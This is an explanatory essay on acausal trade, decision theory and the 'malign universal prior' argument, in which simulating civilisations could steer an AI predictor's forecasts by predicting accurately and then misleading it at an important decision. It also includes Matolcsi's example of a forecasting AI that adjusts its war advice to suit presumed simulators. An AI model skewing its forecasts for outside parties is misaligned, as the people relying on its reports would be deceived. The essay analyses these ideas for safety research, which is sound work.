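# Acausal trade and competition between civilisations through simulated copies and the universal prior

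## How civilisations with no contact could matter to each other

Suppose two civilisations live in separate universes. No signal, object or threat can pass between them, and neither will ever observe whether the other exists. Each can still reason about which physical laws allow intelligent life, what such life tends to want, and how a thoughtful being in the other's position would decide. There is a small literature on whether such reasoning could give one civilisation grounds to act for the other's benefit, or a way to alter what the other believes and does. It consists mostly of forum posts and their comment threads, backed by a few philosophy papers.

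The possible gain is clearest when the two civilisations want different things. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Acausal trade* gives a toy example in which one agent values time, another values space, and either may find itself in a universe rich in the resource it has little use for. A time-lover with plenty of spare space gives up almost nothing by using that space as the space-lover would want. If the space-lover has plenty of spare time and does the same in return, both end up much better off. No goods move between them, but each gets part of another universe used the way it would want, without ever seeing this happen.

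Acausal trade is an exchange of this kind, in which two parties with no causal contact each act for the other's benefit because they predict that the other will do the same. One objection is that a party that cares only about its own surroundings has nothing to gain. The reference page answers that people already care about strangers in distant countries and about the sufferings of the long dead, which shows that such preferences are possible but not how common they are. A more basic worry is that a party could cheat by keeping its spare space while still hoping for the favour. Neither side can punish the other, so the trade depends on whether one party's choice has any bearing on the other's. Decision theorists have argued about that for decades, using a simpler game.

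### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma that carries over well to civilisations with no contact. Two players sit apart, and each can either take 1,000 dollars or leave it, which earns them nothing but gives the other player a million. Leaving the money counts as cooperating, and taking it counts as defecting.

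| | Near-copy cooperates | Near-copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You 1,000,000; copy 1,000,000 | You 0; copy 1,001,000 |
| You defect | You 1,001,000; copy 0 | You 1,000; copy 1,000 |

In either column, defecting pays you 1,000 more. Yet two defectors leave with 1,000 each, where two cooperators would have had a million each.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts with a game in which the other player is an exact copy of you in identical circumstances. If you both decide deterministically, you must make the same choice, so the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects are impossible. Oesterheld then considers near-copies, who might lack one childhood memory, play better basketball, or read the instructions in a different typeface. A near-copy could choose differently from you, but your decision is still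 strong evidence about theirs as long as the differences don't affect the reasoning.

How you should use that evidence depends on your decision theory. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities used to calculate an act's expected utility must track causal dependence and ignore dependence that is only evidential. Your choice has no effect on what happens in the other room, so the probability that the copy cooperates is the same in both rows of the table, and defecting is worth exactly 1,000 more whatever that probability is. Lewis accepted this and would defect however alike the two players were and however sure they were of deciding alike.

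Evidential decision theory ranks an act by the payoff you should expect given that you perform it. Let q be the probability that the near-copy decides as you do. Then:

- cooperating is worth q × 1,000,000
- defecting is worth q × 1,000 + (1 − q) × 1,001,000

If the probability q that your partner chooses as you do is 0.9, cooperating has an expected value of 900,000 and defecting 101,000. The two are equal at q = 0.5005, so cooperating is the better choice even if your partner matches you only slightly more often than chance. Lewis derived the general rule that evidential reasoning favours cooperating once the average estimated reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of what you could keep divided by the value of what you could confer. When what you could keep is worth half of what you could confer, the threshold rises to 0.75. Two species that evolved under different physics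 probably resemble each other only faintly, so in a two-party deal between them, each favour would have to be worth far more to the recipient than to the giver.

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, uses Lewis's replicas but reaches the opposite conclusion. Leslie imagines a deterministic, mirror-symmetric universe with a double of himself in the other half. He cannot cause the double to throw a stone, but he can ensure that it does by throwing one himself. He calls this "quasi-causation" and holds that it works as well as real causation for killing birds. On this view, the argument that defecting pays more "whatever the other does" is wrong because it treats the two choices as disconnected. Leslie supports this with a variant in which an actor tries to imitate you and sometimes slips. The payoff table is the same, yet nobody should defect on the strength of it. This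 is a good reply to anyone who argues from the payoff table alone, but a weaker one to Lewis, because his case rests on causal independence and the actor's imitation is causal.

No experiment will settle this. Oesterheld points out that if you cooperate with an exact copy and collect your million, a causal decision theorist will reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway and you gave up an extra 1,000. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor puts a million in a box only if it predicts that you will leave the 1,000 beside it. Lewis argued that a near-copy's choice plays the same role as the predictor. *On Functional Decision Theory*, which defends the causal answer, concedes that in a version with transparent boxes, most of those who choose rationally leave with 1,000, while nearly all the irrational ones leave with a million. The two sides disagree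 about whether faring worse in this way counts against the choice. Those who think it does have a reason to take acausal trade seriously, while those who side with Lewis need not consider trade any further.

### Choosing a policy before the facts come in

Evidential reasoning has its own weakness, because knowing what others will do can undermine cooperation. Oesterheld illustrates this with a twenty-player version of the game. You have written your letter of cooperation when a postal worker, whose forecasts are almost never wrong, tells you that 18 of the 19 others will defect. Your choice now gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so an evidential reasoner switches to defecting. Everyone else has heard similar news and switched for the same reason. This is a problem for civilisations that try to model each other, since a sufficiently good model of the partner could remove the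 reason to cooperate with it.

Updateless decision theory is a response to problems of this type. An agent that follows it picks the policy that would have looked best before the information arrived, and sticks to it. The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, in which a trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains you nothing, and both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing, although *Updateless decision theory* notes that an agent following either would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. The updateless agent pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100).

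McAllister (2011) states the rule in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before looking at any input, the agent considers every possible mapping from inputs to actions. For each mapping, it multiplies the probability of each possible course of events, given that mapping, by its utility, and adds up the results. It chooses the mapping with the highest total and follows it when an input arrives.

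The time-lover who discovers that its universe is full of space is in much the same position as the person who sees tails, because it is the one called on to give. Doing the favour only makes it worse off in this universe, but a policy of doing such favours may serve it very well across both kinds of universe. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), which introduced updateless decision theory, describes the agent as an algorithm and a universe as a program that runs the algorithm somewhere inside it. Choosing an output then determines what happens in every program that contains the algorithm, or anything logically equivalent to it, regardless of distance or causal contact.

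A causal decision theorist can take part in acausal trade only by committing in advance. If it is going to be copied tomorrow, it can resolve today to cooperate, and that resolution will cause the copies to cooperate. Oesterheld grants this but points out that it covers only copies made from the agent's future self. Civilisations in different universes were never one agent that could have made such a resolution, so a civilisation that consistently follows causal decision theory would not take part. Civilisations that follow evidential or updateless decision theory may take part if they care about places they cannot reach, think it likely enough that a partner exists, and have something to offer that the partner would value.

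If humans are any guide, willing participants are a minority. Oesterheld reports that when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter ran the twenty-player game with friends and colleagues, 14 defected and 6 cooperated, and several cooperators gave reasons unrelated to similarity. Philosophers lean the same way. In the survey Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent took both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20 per cent took only one. We can learn little from either result about civilisations far older than ours, which might or might not converge on a single decision theory.

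The cooperation described so far depends on the parties resembling each other. Hofstadter called this superrationality, and Oesterheld treats it as a special case of acausal trade. In the general case, the parties need not be alike. Each has a model of the other and cooperates if and only if the other does. This threatens an endless regress, because each party must predict the other's prediction of it. Oesterheld cites 2014 work by Barasz and colleagues showing that computer programs with access to each other's source code can sometimes avoid this regress and cooperate. Isolated civilisations have no such access, so they would have to infer each other's policies from general principles, which is far harder. Oesterheld therefore recommends superrationality to humans, while noting that discussions of acausal trade usually concern superintelligent AIs.

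### The universal prior

Trade requires two willing parties, but one civilisation might be able to influence another's predictions without the other's consent. The argument for this depends on a particular way of assigning probabilities.

Anyone who learns from evidence needs some probabilities to begin with. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a starting point meant to serve for any subject whatever, and Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that it comes close to solving the old problem of how to generalise from experience. Write the observations so far as a string of bits, x. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and consider every program p that makes it print something beginning with x. The universal prior is

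M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where length(p) is the number of bits in p. (The sum counts each program only up to the point where x has appeared, so that adding idle bits at the end does not create new entries.) *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* builds the same quantity from a different picture. Feed the computer an endless series of fair coin flips, and M(x) is the chance that its output starts with x. Each further bit that a program needs halves the chance of hitting on it.

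Suppose that only two programs print the data seen so far, one of 10 bits and one of 13. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1, and M(x) is their sum, 9/8,192, or about 0.0011. If the shorter program prints a 0 next and the longer one a 1, the prior gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If the next bit is in fact a 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one alone determines later predictions. Eight different 13-bit programs that make the same prediction would together weigh as much as one 10-bit program that makes a different one.

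A program's length depends on the language it is written in. The universal computer used to measure length is called the reference machine, and a different machine gives a different prior. The difference is limited because any universal machine can imitate a second one if it first reads a translator. If the translator is c bits long, every program for the second machine has an equivalent for the first that is at most c bits longer. The first machine's M(x) is therefore at least 2^(−c) times the second's for every x. As data accumulate, predictions made with the two machines almost surely converge.

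This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the constant c is fixed but can be large. A translator of 100 bits already allows the weights given by two machines to differ by a factor of about 10^30. In the toy example, a machine with a built-in instruction that shortens the 13-bit program to 7 bits reverses the odds to 8 to 1 the other way. The choice of machine can therefore determine the answer when a single decision is made on limited data. *A Technical Introduction* adds that even the constant-factor guarantee fails for the weight that random code gives to a hypothesis, as opposed to a string of data. This affects any claim that some civilisation's universe carries a lot of weight, because which universes count as simple is a question about hypotheses.

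The prior is also uncomputable. Finding M(x) exactly requires knowing whether each program will ever print x, and no general method can distinguish a program that will print it in a billion years from one that never will. The best available procedure runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−length(p)) each time a program p prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can know at any stage how far it still has to go. Since nobody can use the universal prior as it stands, Rathmanner and Hutter present it as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. A civilisation that wanted to exploit someone's reliance on the prior would therefore depend on the approximation sharing the relevant features of the ideal.

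### Whether the other universes have to exist

Both strands assume that many other civilisations exist. Oesterheld collects the physical reasons to think they do. Space may be infinite, and in 2003 the cosmologist Max Tegmark called this the simplest and most popular model. Eternal inflation would produce many universes with different constants, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics would add other branches of our own universe. The most speculative reason is modal realism, the view that every possible world is as real as this one.

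The ideas later in that list have less support. Oesterheld reports informal polls in which between 10 and 50 per cent of physicists accepted many worlds, and names Adrian Kent as a critic. Modal realism is controversial, and physicists rarely discuss it. Infinite space is the most widely accepted of these ideas, but the distant civilisations it implies would live under physical laws like ours. The argument from the universal prior needs civilisations in universes with simpler laws, which requires something much closer to modal realism. David Lewis, the best-known defender of modal realism, believed in other worlds but would still have defected against a duplicate in one of them, so a person can believe in many universes without accepting the decision theory.

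Some writers hold that we should reason as if other universes exist even if we doubt that they do. Oesterheld argues for this on prudential grounds. If there are many correlated agents, your decision in effect settles far more than if there are few, so the large world deserves more weight than its probability alone would give it. Oesterheld concedes that this depends on your values, since someone who cares about average welfare has more influence in a small world and should give more weight to that case. Wei Dai proposed treating the totality of mathematical structures as the "default setting" for a decision theory, because nobody can rule out their physical existence and people might have preferences about them regardless. But full-strength modal realism threatens to make choice pointless, because everything happens somewhere whatever anyone does. The usual solution is a measure, which weights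 worlds or observers so that the weights sum to a finite total.

Influence through the universal prior, M, requires fewer assumptions than trade does. M sums over all programs, including those that compute entire universes with inhabitants, and it gives these programs weight whether or not anything exists beyond our own universe. They would contribute to the forecasts of a predictor that relied on M even if the predictor assigned a high probability to ours being the only universe.

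### Two proposed channels

Lewis remarked that the best way to predict someone is to build a replica and watch what it does, and he was willing to count bits in a computer or beads on an abacus as replicas. Replicas have also been proposed as a way to influence a decision-maker without contact. A civilisation would simulate copies of the decision-maker, running its decision process in situations it cannot tell apart from its original one. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives the example of an advanced forecasting machine that has to advise humanity on a war. The machine reasons that most instances of itself in this position are simulations that take little compute and whose makers control what it will observe next, so it adjusts its forecast to suit them.

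The other channel is the universal prior. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that some of the short programs behind a prediction may compute universes whose inhabitants deliberately tamper with the output. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out this argument at more length. Through either channel, several civilisations might push the same prediction in different directions. Acausal competition is this rivalry between causally separate parties to sway the same prediction or decision in some other world. Matolcsi regards the two channels as one argument in two settings, except that simulators in the first need the computing power to run many copies, while those in the second need a universe, and a place within it, that takes few bits to describe.

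## How a civilisation could shape predictions made in another universe

Christiano's argument starts with an AI that watches the world through a camera. Its builders record the camera's signal as a string of bits, use the universal prior to predict the next bits, and base economically significant decisions on the predictions. The shortest programs that fit the recording carry most of the weight, and the argument is about what those programs are likely to compute.

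One candidate program computes our universe from its beginning and outputs what the camera records. The laws of physics may take little space to write down, but locating the camera takes much more. The program has to pick out one planet among an enormous number and one device on it, then specify how the device moves and how its electrical states correspond to 0s and 1s. Christiano expected such a program to be much shorter than anything existing compression software could produce, but still long enough that a competing program could be shorter.

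Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* replaces the camera with a person typing and compares several programs that would predict the next keystroke. A program could compute the typist and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. It could also compute a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, then print what the typist does in their simulation. The universal prior favours short programs and ignores running time, so a program that computes far more can still get more weight. The initial state of the universe, for instance, is probably simpler to describe than the present state of a room. If another universe has simpler laws than ours, and its inhabitants' simulation makes the typist easy to find, the program that computes that universe could be the shortest of all.

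Xu uses an imaginary programming language to show how an indirect program can be shorter than a direct one. The language is Python, except that the programmer must type each letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters, 50 of them for the word "print". But Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as ordinary Python code. Typing each letter of "exec" ten times and putting the normal program in quotation marks takes 66 characters, and in longer programs this method saves nine more for each additional letter of code. Nearly every short program in this language would therefore use exec, and would lose any safety feature that the language had added to Python. In the universal prior, another universe might offer a similar shortcut, but its inhabitants could influence the resulting predictions.

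### The premises

Christiano gave the argument as informal prose, with no proof. It comes to eight premises:

1. Short programs specify whole universes. A few simple rules, run for long enough, can produce a rich world.
2. Some of these universes contain agents with goals, who spread and come to control much of their world.
3. Some of the agents learn that a short program computes their world, and conclude that their behaviour contributes to the universal prior.
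4. Some of them want to use this influence, because someone elsewhere may rely on the prior for a decision they care about.
5. They find output channels they can control. An output channel is the part of a simulated universe that a program reads off as its prediction.
6. Through these channels they emit correct predictions of what the decision-maker observes, so that the program computing their world keeps its weight.
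7. When an important decision comes, they emit a prediction that pushes it their way.
8. At that moment, programs like theirs hold a substantial share of the weight, because few programs that predict equally well are as short.

Christiano expected the first premise to hold even for tiny programs. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a table of rules and its current internal state. He guessed that machines with only two to four states could run a universe hospitable to life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead, where a cell's next state depends only on its present state and the number of living neighbours. These simple rules produce very elaborate behaviour, but whether they would ever produce intelligent life is conjecture. Xu is optimistic, arguing that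 evolution is a simple mathematical regularity and so likely to recur in many universes.

The third premise requires a complete theory of physics, including the initial conditions. Christiano thought humans would probably have one within a billion years, and the argument needs only a reasonable fraction of civilisations to find one. To illustrate a possible motive, Xu imagines people in our universe using the prior to choose which program to write and run next. A civilisation that influenced that choice could bring itself, or machines that share its values, into our world.

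The argument does not require most civilisations to behave like this. If one in a thousand would, then among a thousand universes with programs of about the same length, roughly one contains a civilisation that makes the attempt. Singling it out takes about 10 extra bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. Christiano regarded 10 bits as small compared with the number needed to describe the camera's data in the ordinary way. But if a civilisation had to meet ten conditions, each with odds of one in a thousand, singling it out would take about 100 extra bits, which lowers its probability by a factor of about 10^30.

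The sixth premise is the most demanding. Christiano calls this step getting a foot in the door, in a passage quoted in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024). The civilisation looks across the universes it cares about for places where someone uses the universal prior to make important decisions. It picks one at random, favouring those where the decision matters most to it and where the prior gives its own universe a lot of weight, and then outputs the bits it expects that person to observe. Nostalgebraist objects that no one inside a computable universe can simulate a person who uses an uncomputable prior. The civilisation would have to study people who use an approximation, or reason about users of the prior in general terms, and the argument includes no account of how either would work.

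The seventh premise is limited because a wrong bit rules a program out, so on Christiano's account the civilisation loses some of its weight whenever it misleads. Replying to a review of Xu's post, he named two conditions under which misleading would still be worthwhile: there must be important decisions on which the decision-maker gets no useful feedback, and the civilisation must be able to recognise them. For example, a false forecast could persuade someone to hand over control of their future before anyone can check it.

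### Output channels

Humans could control an output channel too. Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. By moving iron about, we could make this program print whatever we liked. This would give us almost no influence over predictions, because a program that has to specify the Moon, iron, cubic metres and a calendar is so long that it carries very little weight in the universal prior.

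An ambitious civilisation would therefore look for channels that take few bits to describe. In the Game of Life, the cells that were alive at the start are easier to specify than most others, and reporting a cell's state directly is simpler than reporting its opposite. Inhabitants following this reasoning would try to control the region around the original living cells. Even without evidence of which channel counts, they could list the plausible reading rules, weight each by its length, and transmit through many channels at once, putting most effort into those that are easy to describe and control. Michael Cohen disputes this step on information-theoretic grounds, arguing that nothing inside a universe reveals how its output works.

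Xu thinks a civilisation might get most of the influence available to it by controlling a few very small regions of space, because a reading rule's weight halves with each added bit. If there were one rule of each length, the three shortest would have seven-eighths of the total weight. But the number of possible rules also grows with length. If it nearly doubled with each added bit, the weight would be spread over a great many rules, and the civilisation would have to control much more of its universe to get the same share of influence. Nobody has worked out which case is closer to the truth for any universe with inhabitants.

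### Christiano's story of an attempt

Christiano later judged his 2016 version unclear and retold it from the viewpoint of a civilisation that comes to suspect it exists only in someone's thoughts about the universal prior. He warned that the story was not particularly realistic. The civilisation lasts an immensely long time, spreads through its universe and completes its physics, which fits on a Turing machine with 22 states. By then it has simulated astronomical numbers of other civilisations, and it knows that perhaps one in a million defines a universal prior using Turing machines or something equivalent. Its people see small Turing machines as a by-product of how some societies do computer science, not as anything profound. So finding that their own universe is one is evidence, though not decisive, that somebody is considering their world as a hypothesis.

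They decide to invest a tiny fraction of their resources in this possibility. They can reduce the expected use of resources by drawing lots and going ahead with a probability of only 1 per cent, which lowers the weight of their attempt by less than 7 bits. Christiano points out that a party with a large lead can accept a lower weight and still keep most of its influence. If the influencers' programs outweigh all others by 1,000 to 1, they have 99.9 per cent of the forecast, and halving their weight still leaves them with 99.8 per cent. Even the 1 per cent lottery would leave them with 91 per cent. Without a large lead, or with other influencers after the same forecast, drawing lots reduces their share much more.

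The civilisation then carries out research on the scale of a billion billion years of effort. It runs historical simulations to learn who uses a prior that favours its universe, what decisions they face, and how they connect the prior to their sensors. It also studies the ways a program computing its universe might produce output. Most are beyond its control, some because the output began long before anyone was alive. But others start extremely late, or only after an event that never occurs naturally and that the civilisation can bring about.

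To choose what to transmit, it samples other civilisations, identifies the data each one feeds into its predictor, and favours cases where its own universe has a high prior probability and corrupting the forecast would be most valuable. It writes out the chosen sequence in every way that takes few of its resources. It conducts extreme high-energy experiments, builds structures so large that a crude reading rule would detect them, sets a field to particular values at a significant point, or builds vast numbers of cameras. It keeps transmitting indefinitely without ever learning whether any of this worked. If it concludes that its main rivals are other influencers, Christiano expects it to bargain with them to avoid waste.

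Christiano has in mind a predictor that reasons about the universal prior in the abstract, without running all these Turing machines. It only imagines the civilisation, so the dispute between decision theories matters again. When a real computer runs the program, the inhabitants' acts cause its output. When someone merely reasons about what the program would print, the inhabitants can influence the conclusion only in the sense that their choice and the reasoning about it match. Evidential or updateless agents might act on that, while causal decision theorists would not. Christiano accepts that if only a small fraction of civilisations reason in the required way, the influencers' weight falls accordingly, and that if none do, the argument fails. He thinks the argument is most robust when the predictor simulates the early history of some civilisations to check whether they commit themselves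 to the scheme. A commitment made inside such a simulation has an ordinary causal effect on the forecast.

### The anthropic update

No forecaster can do well everywhere, since any probability it gives to one continuation must come from another. Xu observes that no method of prediction, including the influencers', beats the universal prior across every possible distribution over strings. But the influencers gain nothing from predicting events in a lifeless universe, or in one where nobody consults the prior, so they can give up accuracy there and concentrate on cases where a forecast can change something they care about. The anthropic update is the advantage they gain by concentrating on worlds where important decisions rest on a prior that favours them.

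Part of the advantage comes from focusing on data that matter to decision-makers. Wyeth (2025) explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that nothing in the universal prior specifies that its data come from a thinking being. The bits could just as well describe the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. An ordinary program must therefore use some of its length to pick out a planet with life and a sensor attached to something that makes decisions. A civilisation that cares only about decision-makers already ignores stars and dust clouds, so the program computing its universe does not need that part of the description.

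The rest comes from the reference machine. Suppose people across many universes use a million different reference machines, all equally often, and the influencers' universe has a short program on only one of them. On the other machines, their universe has almost no weight and their output makes no difference, so they lose nothing by assuming that their audience uses the one machine that favours them. A program that spread its predictions evenly over users of all one million machines would give the right data only a millionth of the probability that the influencers can give it.

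A program without inhabitants could in principle make the same assumption, but it would have to describe the reference machine in that machine's own language. Christiano expects this description to take far more bits than the simplest universes do. The influencers' program needs no such description because they learn which machines favour them by studying their own physics. Christiano later said, more tentatively, that he still thought this part of the update worked but that he might be missing something.

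### Xu's estimates

Xu tries to estimate how much code it takes to specify a universe with inhabitants, starting from a contest among programmers to write the Game of Life in as little code as possible. Known solutions take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the smallest, reasoning that influencers concentrate on the reference machines that suit them. The universe also needs a starting pattern. The smallest pattern known to grow forever needs 10 cells, and a close relative of the game has a 12-cell pattern that copies itself. From this Xu guesses that some pattern within an 8-by-8 square, which takes 64 bits (8 bytes) to specify, could lead to intelligent life. Xu adds another 2 bytes for a rule for reading the output, such as sampling one particular cell at very long intervals.

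| Quantity | Xu's figure | In bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Life rules | 6 bytes | 48 | A real program, in the most favourable language |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | 64 | Guess |
| Rule for reading the output | 2 bytes | 16 | Guess |
| Whole universe with inhabitants | About 16 bytes (range 10 to 1,000) | 128 (80 to 8,000) | Mostly guesswork |
| Data available when the decision comes | About a megabyte | About 8 million | Guess |
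| Share of universes using a favourable reference machine | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | 20 to 30 | Guess |
| Share of decisions that are important | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Guess |

The anthropic update combines the figures for the reference machine and for important decisions. A probability of one in N is equivalent to log₂ N bits, so one in a thousand is 10.0 bits, one in a million is 19.9, and one in a billion is 29.9. If the two restrictions are independent, the influencers gain between 30 and 40 bits, or a factor of a billion to a trillion. Xu prefaces the reference-machine figure with "I am not sure" and calls one in a thousand conservative. Neither figure is based on data, and it is hard to see what data could inform them.

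The update is a factor of a trillion, or about 40 bits, which is small compared with the uncertainty about premise 2. Xu's range for the description length of a universe with inhabitants runs from 80 to 8,000 bits, a spread around 200 times larger than the update. The update would settle a contest between two programs of nearly equal length, but it would not be enough for a civilisation whose program was 500 bits longer than an ordinary description of the camera.

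Xu's megabyte figure may be too high, because a megabyte of observations need not require a megabyte of program. Xu reasons that by the time anyone uses the prior for an important decision, the observations will contain at least a million bytes of information, so every surviving program will be at least that long. By Xu's estimate, specifying a universe with inhabitants takes no more than 1,000 of those bytes, and the rest can specify one whose inhabitants are especially keen to influence this decision. But if our universe has simple laws, a program that computes it and locates the camera could print any amount of footage and still be quite short. The influencers have to compete with that program, whose length Xu does not estimate. Xu does concede that the megabyte estimate may have the reasoning backwards.

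Christiano gave the influencers more weight than Xu did. He thought that, excluding programs that do nothing interesting, such civilisations might have more than a millionth or a billionth of the initial weight, which corresponds to 20 or 30 bits. A single program of 128 bits has a weight of about 3 × 10^−39. The two figures measure different things, since Christiano's covers all such civilisations together and leaves out the uninteresting programs, but they differ by about 100 bits, more than twice the largest value of the anthropic update.

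Xu also suggests that the people using the prior could remove most of the update by letting very precise historical data determine their choice of reference machine. A civilisation that could not reproduce this history in detail would not know which machine to expect, so it would lose the 20 to 30 bits and keep only the 10 that come from importance. Xu thinks this defence could fail if some universes have enough computing power to simulate the history exactly, or if influencers from different universes coordinate so that it no longer matters which of them the chosen machine favours.

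### Objections and replies

According to some objections, the influencers may exist but be unable to reach a useful channel. Most of our universe is too far away for us ever to affect, so the simplest places to read it from may well be out of our reach. In the Game of Life, the difficulty is time. A very simple rule would read one cell from the first moment onwards, but life appears much later and cannot change the output already read from that cell. Xu's reply, which comes from Christiano, is that the ordinary program has the same problem, because it also needs an awkward starting time and place to predict what someone types after a certain moment. A program that reads the influencers' channel only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well.

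Xu adds that some late starting times can be specified in few bits. An arbitrary 100-digit number takes about 330 bits, but 10^99 takes only a few characters. Wyeth, crediting Abram Demski, still lists late times as an obstacle, because a pointer to a very late moment may be too complicated. This is a serious problem if the program has to specify the moment when a simulation happens to be running. It matters much less if the civilisation can choose the moment, because it could work out which round numbers are easiest to describe and transmit at those times. The problem of location is harder to avoid, because a civilisation that can never reach the simplest location must use a longer rule. How much longer depends on the details of its physics.

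Speed could also be an obstacle. A simple rule might sample a cell at every tick of the Game of Life's clock, and no civilisation could simulate a moment of Earth's history between one tick and the next. Xu answers that it could run the simulation beforehand, store the results, and broadcast them later at full speed. This works only if some machine can set a cell to any chosen value at every tick, and Xu accepts that such a machine may be impossible. Our own universe may have simple channels that physics prevents anyone from controlling freely, for example because nothing travels faster than light. Without such a machine, the civilisation would use the simplest channel it could control. Xu's 2-byte rule reads its cell at very long intervals, which would leave plenty of time between bits, so speed seems a smaller problem than reach, at least in the Game of Life.

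The remaining objection is that hostile programs should never matter much. A program that predicts the first N bits correctly and then turns hostile appears to need extra code for the change, including when to make it and what to do afterwards. A program that simply kept predicting correctly would be shorter and so would carry more weight.

Xu replies that the program contains only the physics, a starting state and a rule for reading the output. The hostility comes from its inhabitants, who decide to predict accurately for a time and then mislead, just as elections arise in our universe although its physical laws don't specify them. Removing the hostile turn would therefore not shorten the program, and a programmer would have to add code to keep the inhabitants honest.

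This answers the objection as stated, but it depends on the inhabitants arising from simple physics. Wyeth points out that if a program had to describe intelligence directly, it would be simpler to use that description to identify the decision-maker and leave out the other universe. Christiano suspected that some civilisations that predict well would "play it straight" and keep predicting accurately indefinitely, though he expected most to have an agenda. The accurate ones would also keep their weight, and they would pull the forecast towards the truth. If they held half of the influencers' weight at the time of a decision, the rest could shift the probability of any outcome by at most 50 percentage points, and by less if they disagreed about which way to shift it.

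## Whether deliberate influence would outweigh ordinary physics

The last premise of Christiano's argument is that the influencers hold a substantial share of the weight when the decision comes. Whether they do depends on program lengths. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so if two programs print the same camera footage up to the decision and then disagree, and one is 10 bits shorter, the shorter one gets 99.9 per cent of the weight in the forecast.

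The ordinary program costs L + S bits:

- L describes our physics and the starting state of our universe
- S locates the camera and turns its signal into 0s and 1s

The influencers' program costs U + C + W + T bits:

- U describes a universe that produces a civilisation
- C describes an output channel that the civilisation can control
- W singles out the civilisations that attempt this and eventually mislead (10 bits if one in a thousand does)
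- T picks out our footage from everything the civilisation transmits

T is easy to overlook. A civilisation that wants to sway many decisions has to divide its transmissions among them, and only the part that matches our footage counts here. Michael Cohen, arguing with Christiano in a comment thread, pointed out that T repeats most of the ordinary program's cost. Suppose the influencers sample data streams from the universal prior and discard those on which no important decision rests. Our footage starts with a weight of 2^−(L+S). If the streams they keep make up a fraction 2^−A of the total weight, discarding the rest multiplies the weight of each remaining stream by 2^A. So T = L + S − A, and the influencers' program costs

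(L + S) + (U + C + W − A).

The description length of our world and our camera now appears in both sums and cancels. The influencers win if A is greater than U + C + W, however complicated our physics is.

The cost of the influencers' universe roughly cancels too. An important decision can only happen in a universe with life, and specifying one of those takes about U bits whoever lives there. Call the further cost of picking out a decision-maker's data, rather than some other stream from the same universe, I. Then A is about U + I, and the influencers win if

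I > C + W.

This is a sketch, because it treats both universes as typical of those with life. Christiano cancels the same terms and supposes, for illustration, that one stream in a quadrillion is worth influencing, which makes I about 50 bits. If one civilisation in a thousand makes the attempt, the influencers would lead by 10 bits with a channel that requires 30 bits, and trail by 20 with one that requires 60. Xu guessed that concentrating on favourable reference machines would gain them another 20 to 30 bits.

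The inequality has no term specific to our camera. Christiano concludes that influencers control nearly every important prediction made with that prior if they win at all, and very few otherwise. They would control a moderate share only if the two sides of the inequality were nearly equal.

### Cohen's objection and Christiano's reply

Cohen's main objection is about C. The inhabitants of a simulated universe can study the rules that move their world forward, but the rules for printing its output are a separate part of the program. Cohen imagines a Turing machine with ten internal states that reads three tapes, which gives 80 combinations of state and symbols. For each combination, the machine prints a 0, a 1 or nothing, so there are 3^80 possible output rules. The inhabitants have no reason to prefer any of them, so a guess has about one chance in 10^38 of being right.

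Intelligence doesn't improve these odds. If agents know only how likely each rule is, the average log-probability that they act on the true one is at most −127 bits, the negative of the entropy. A program that relies on their guess therefore saves no bits, on average, over one that states the output rule.

Cohen also doubts that the inhabitants would guess, as they sometimes do in Christiano's story by drawing lots and then acting as if the result were true. An agent offered either a certain 0.9 or an even chance of 0 or 1 takes the 0.9, rather than tossing a coin and then treating the gamble as sure to yield 1. Nor does Cohen think that drawing lots over whether to make the attempt would make it more worthwhile. Buying 100-dollar shoes with a probability of 1 per cent cuts the expected price to a dollar, but it also leaves a 99 per cent chance of not getting the shoes.

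Christiano replied that the civilisation doesn't need to find the one true rule. It can ignore the great majority of rules, which nobody could control, and supply data to many of the others at once through the physics experiments, giant structures and cameras in his story. Its success then depends on whether the rules that read any of these outweigh the rules that read one old camera. In the Game of Life, that camera's data might be the magnetisation of part of a moving hard drive, which only a very elaborate rule could read. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe any rule for reading the camera that Christiano couldn't beat with a simpler rule for reading something the civilisation controls. He granted that the camera has an advantage because it comes earlier in history, when a rule has fewer other things to pick up, but he thought the advantage was small.

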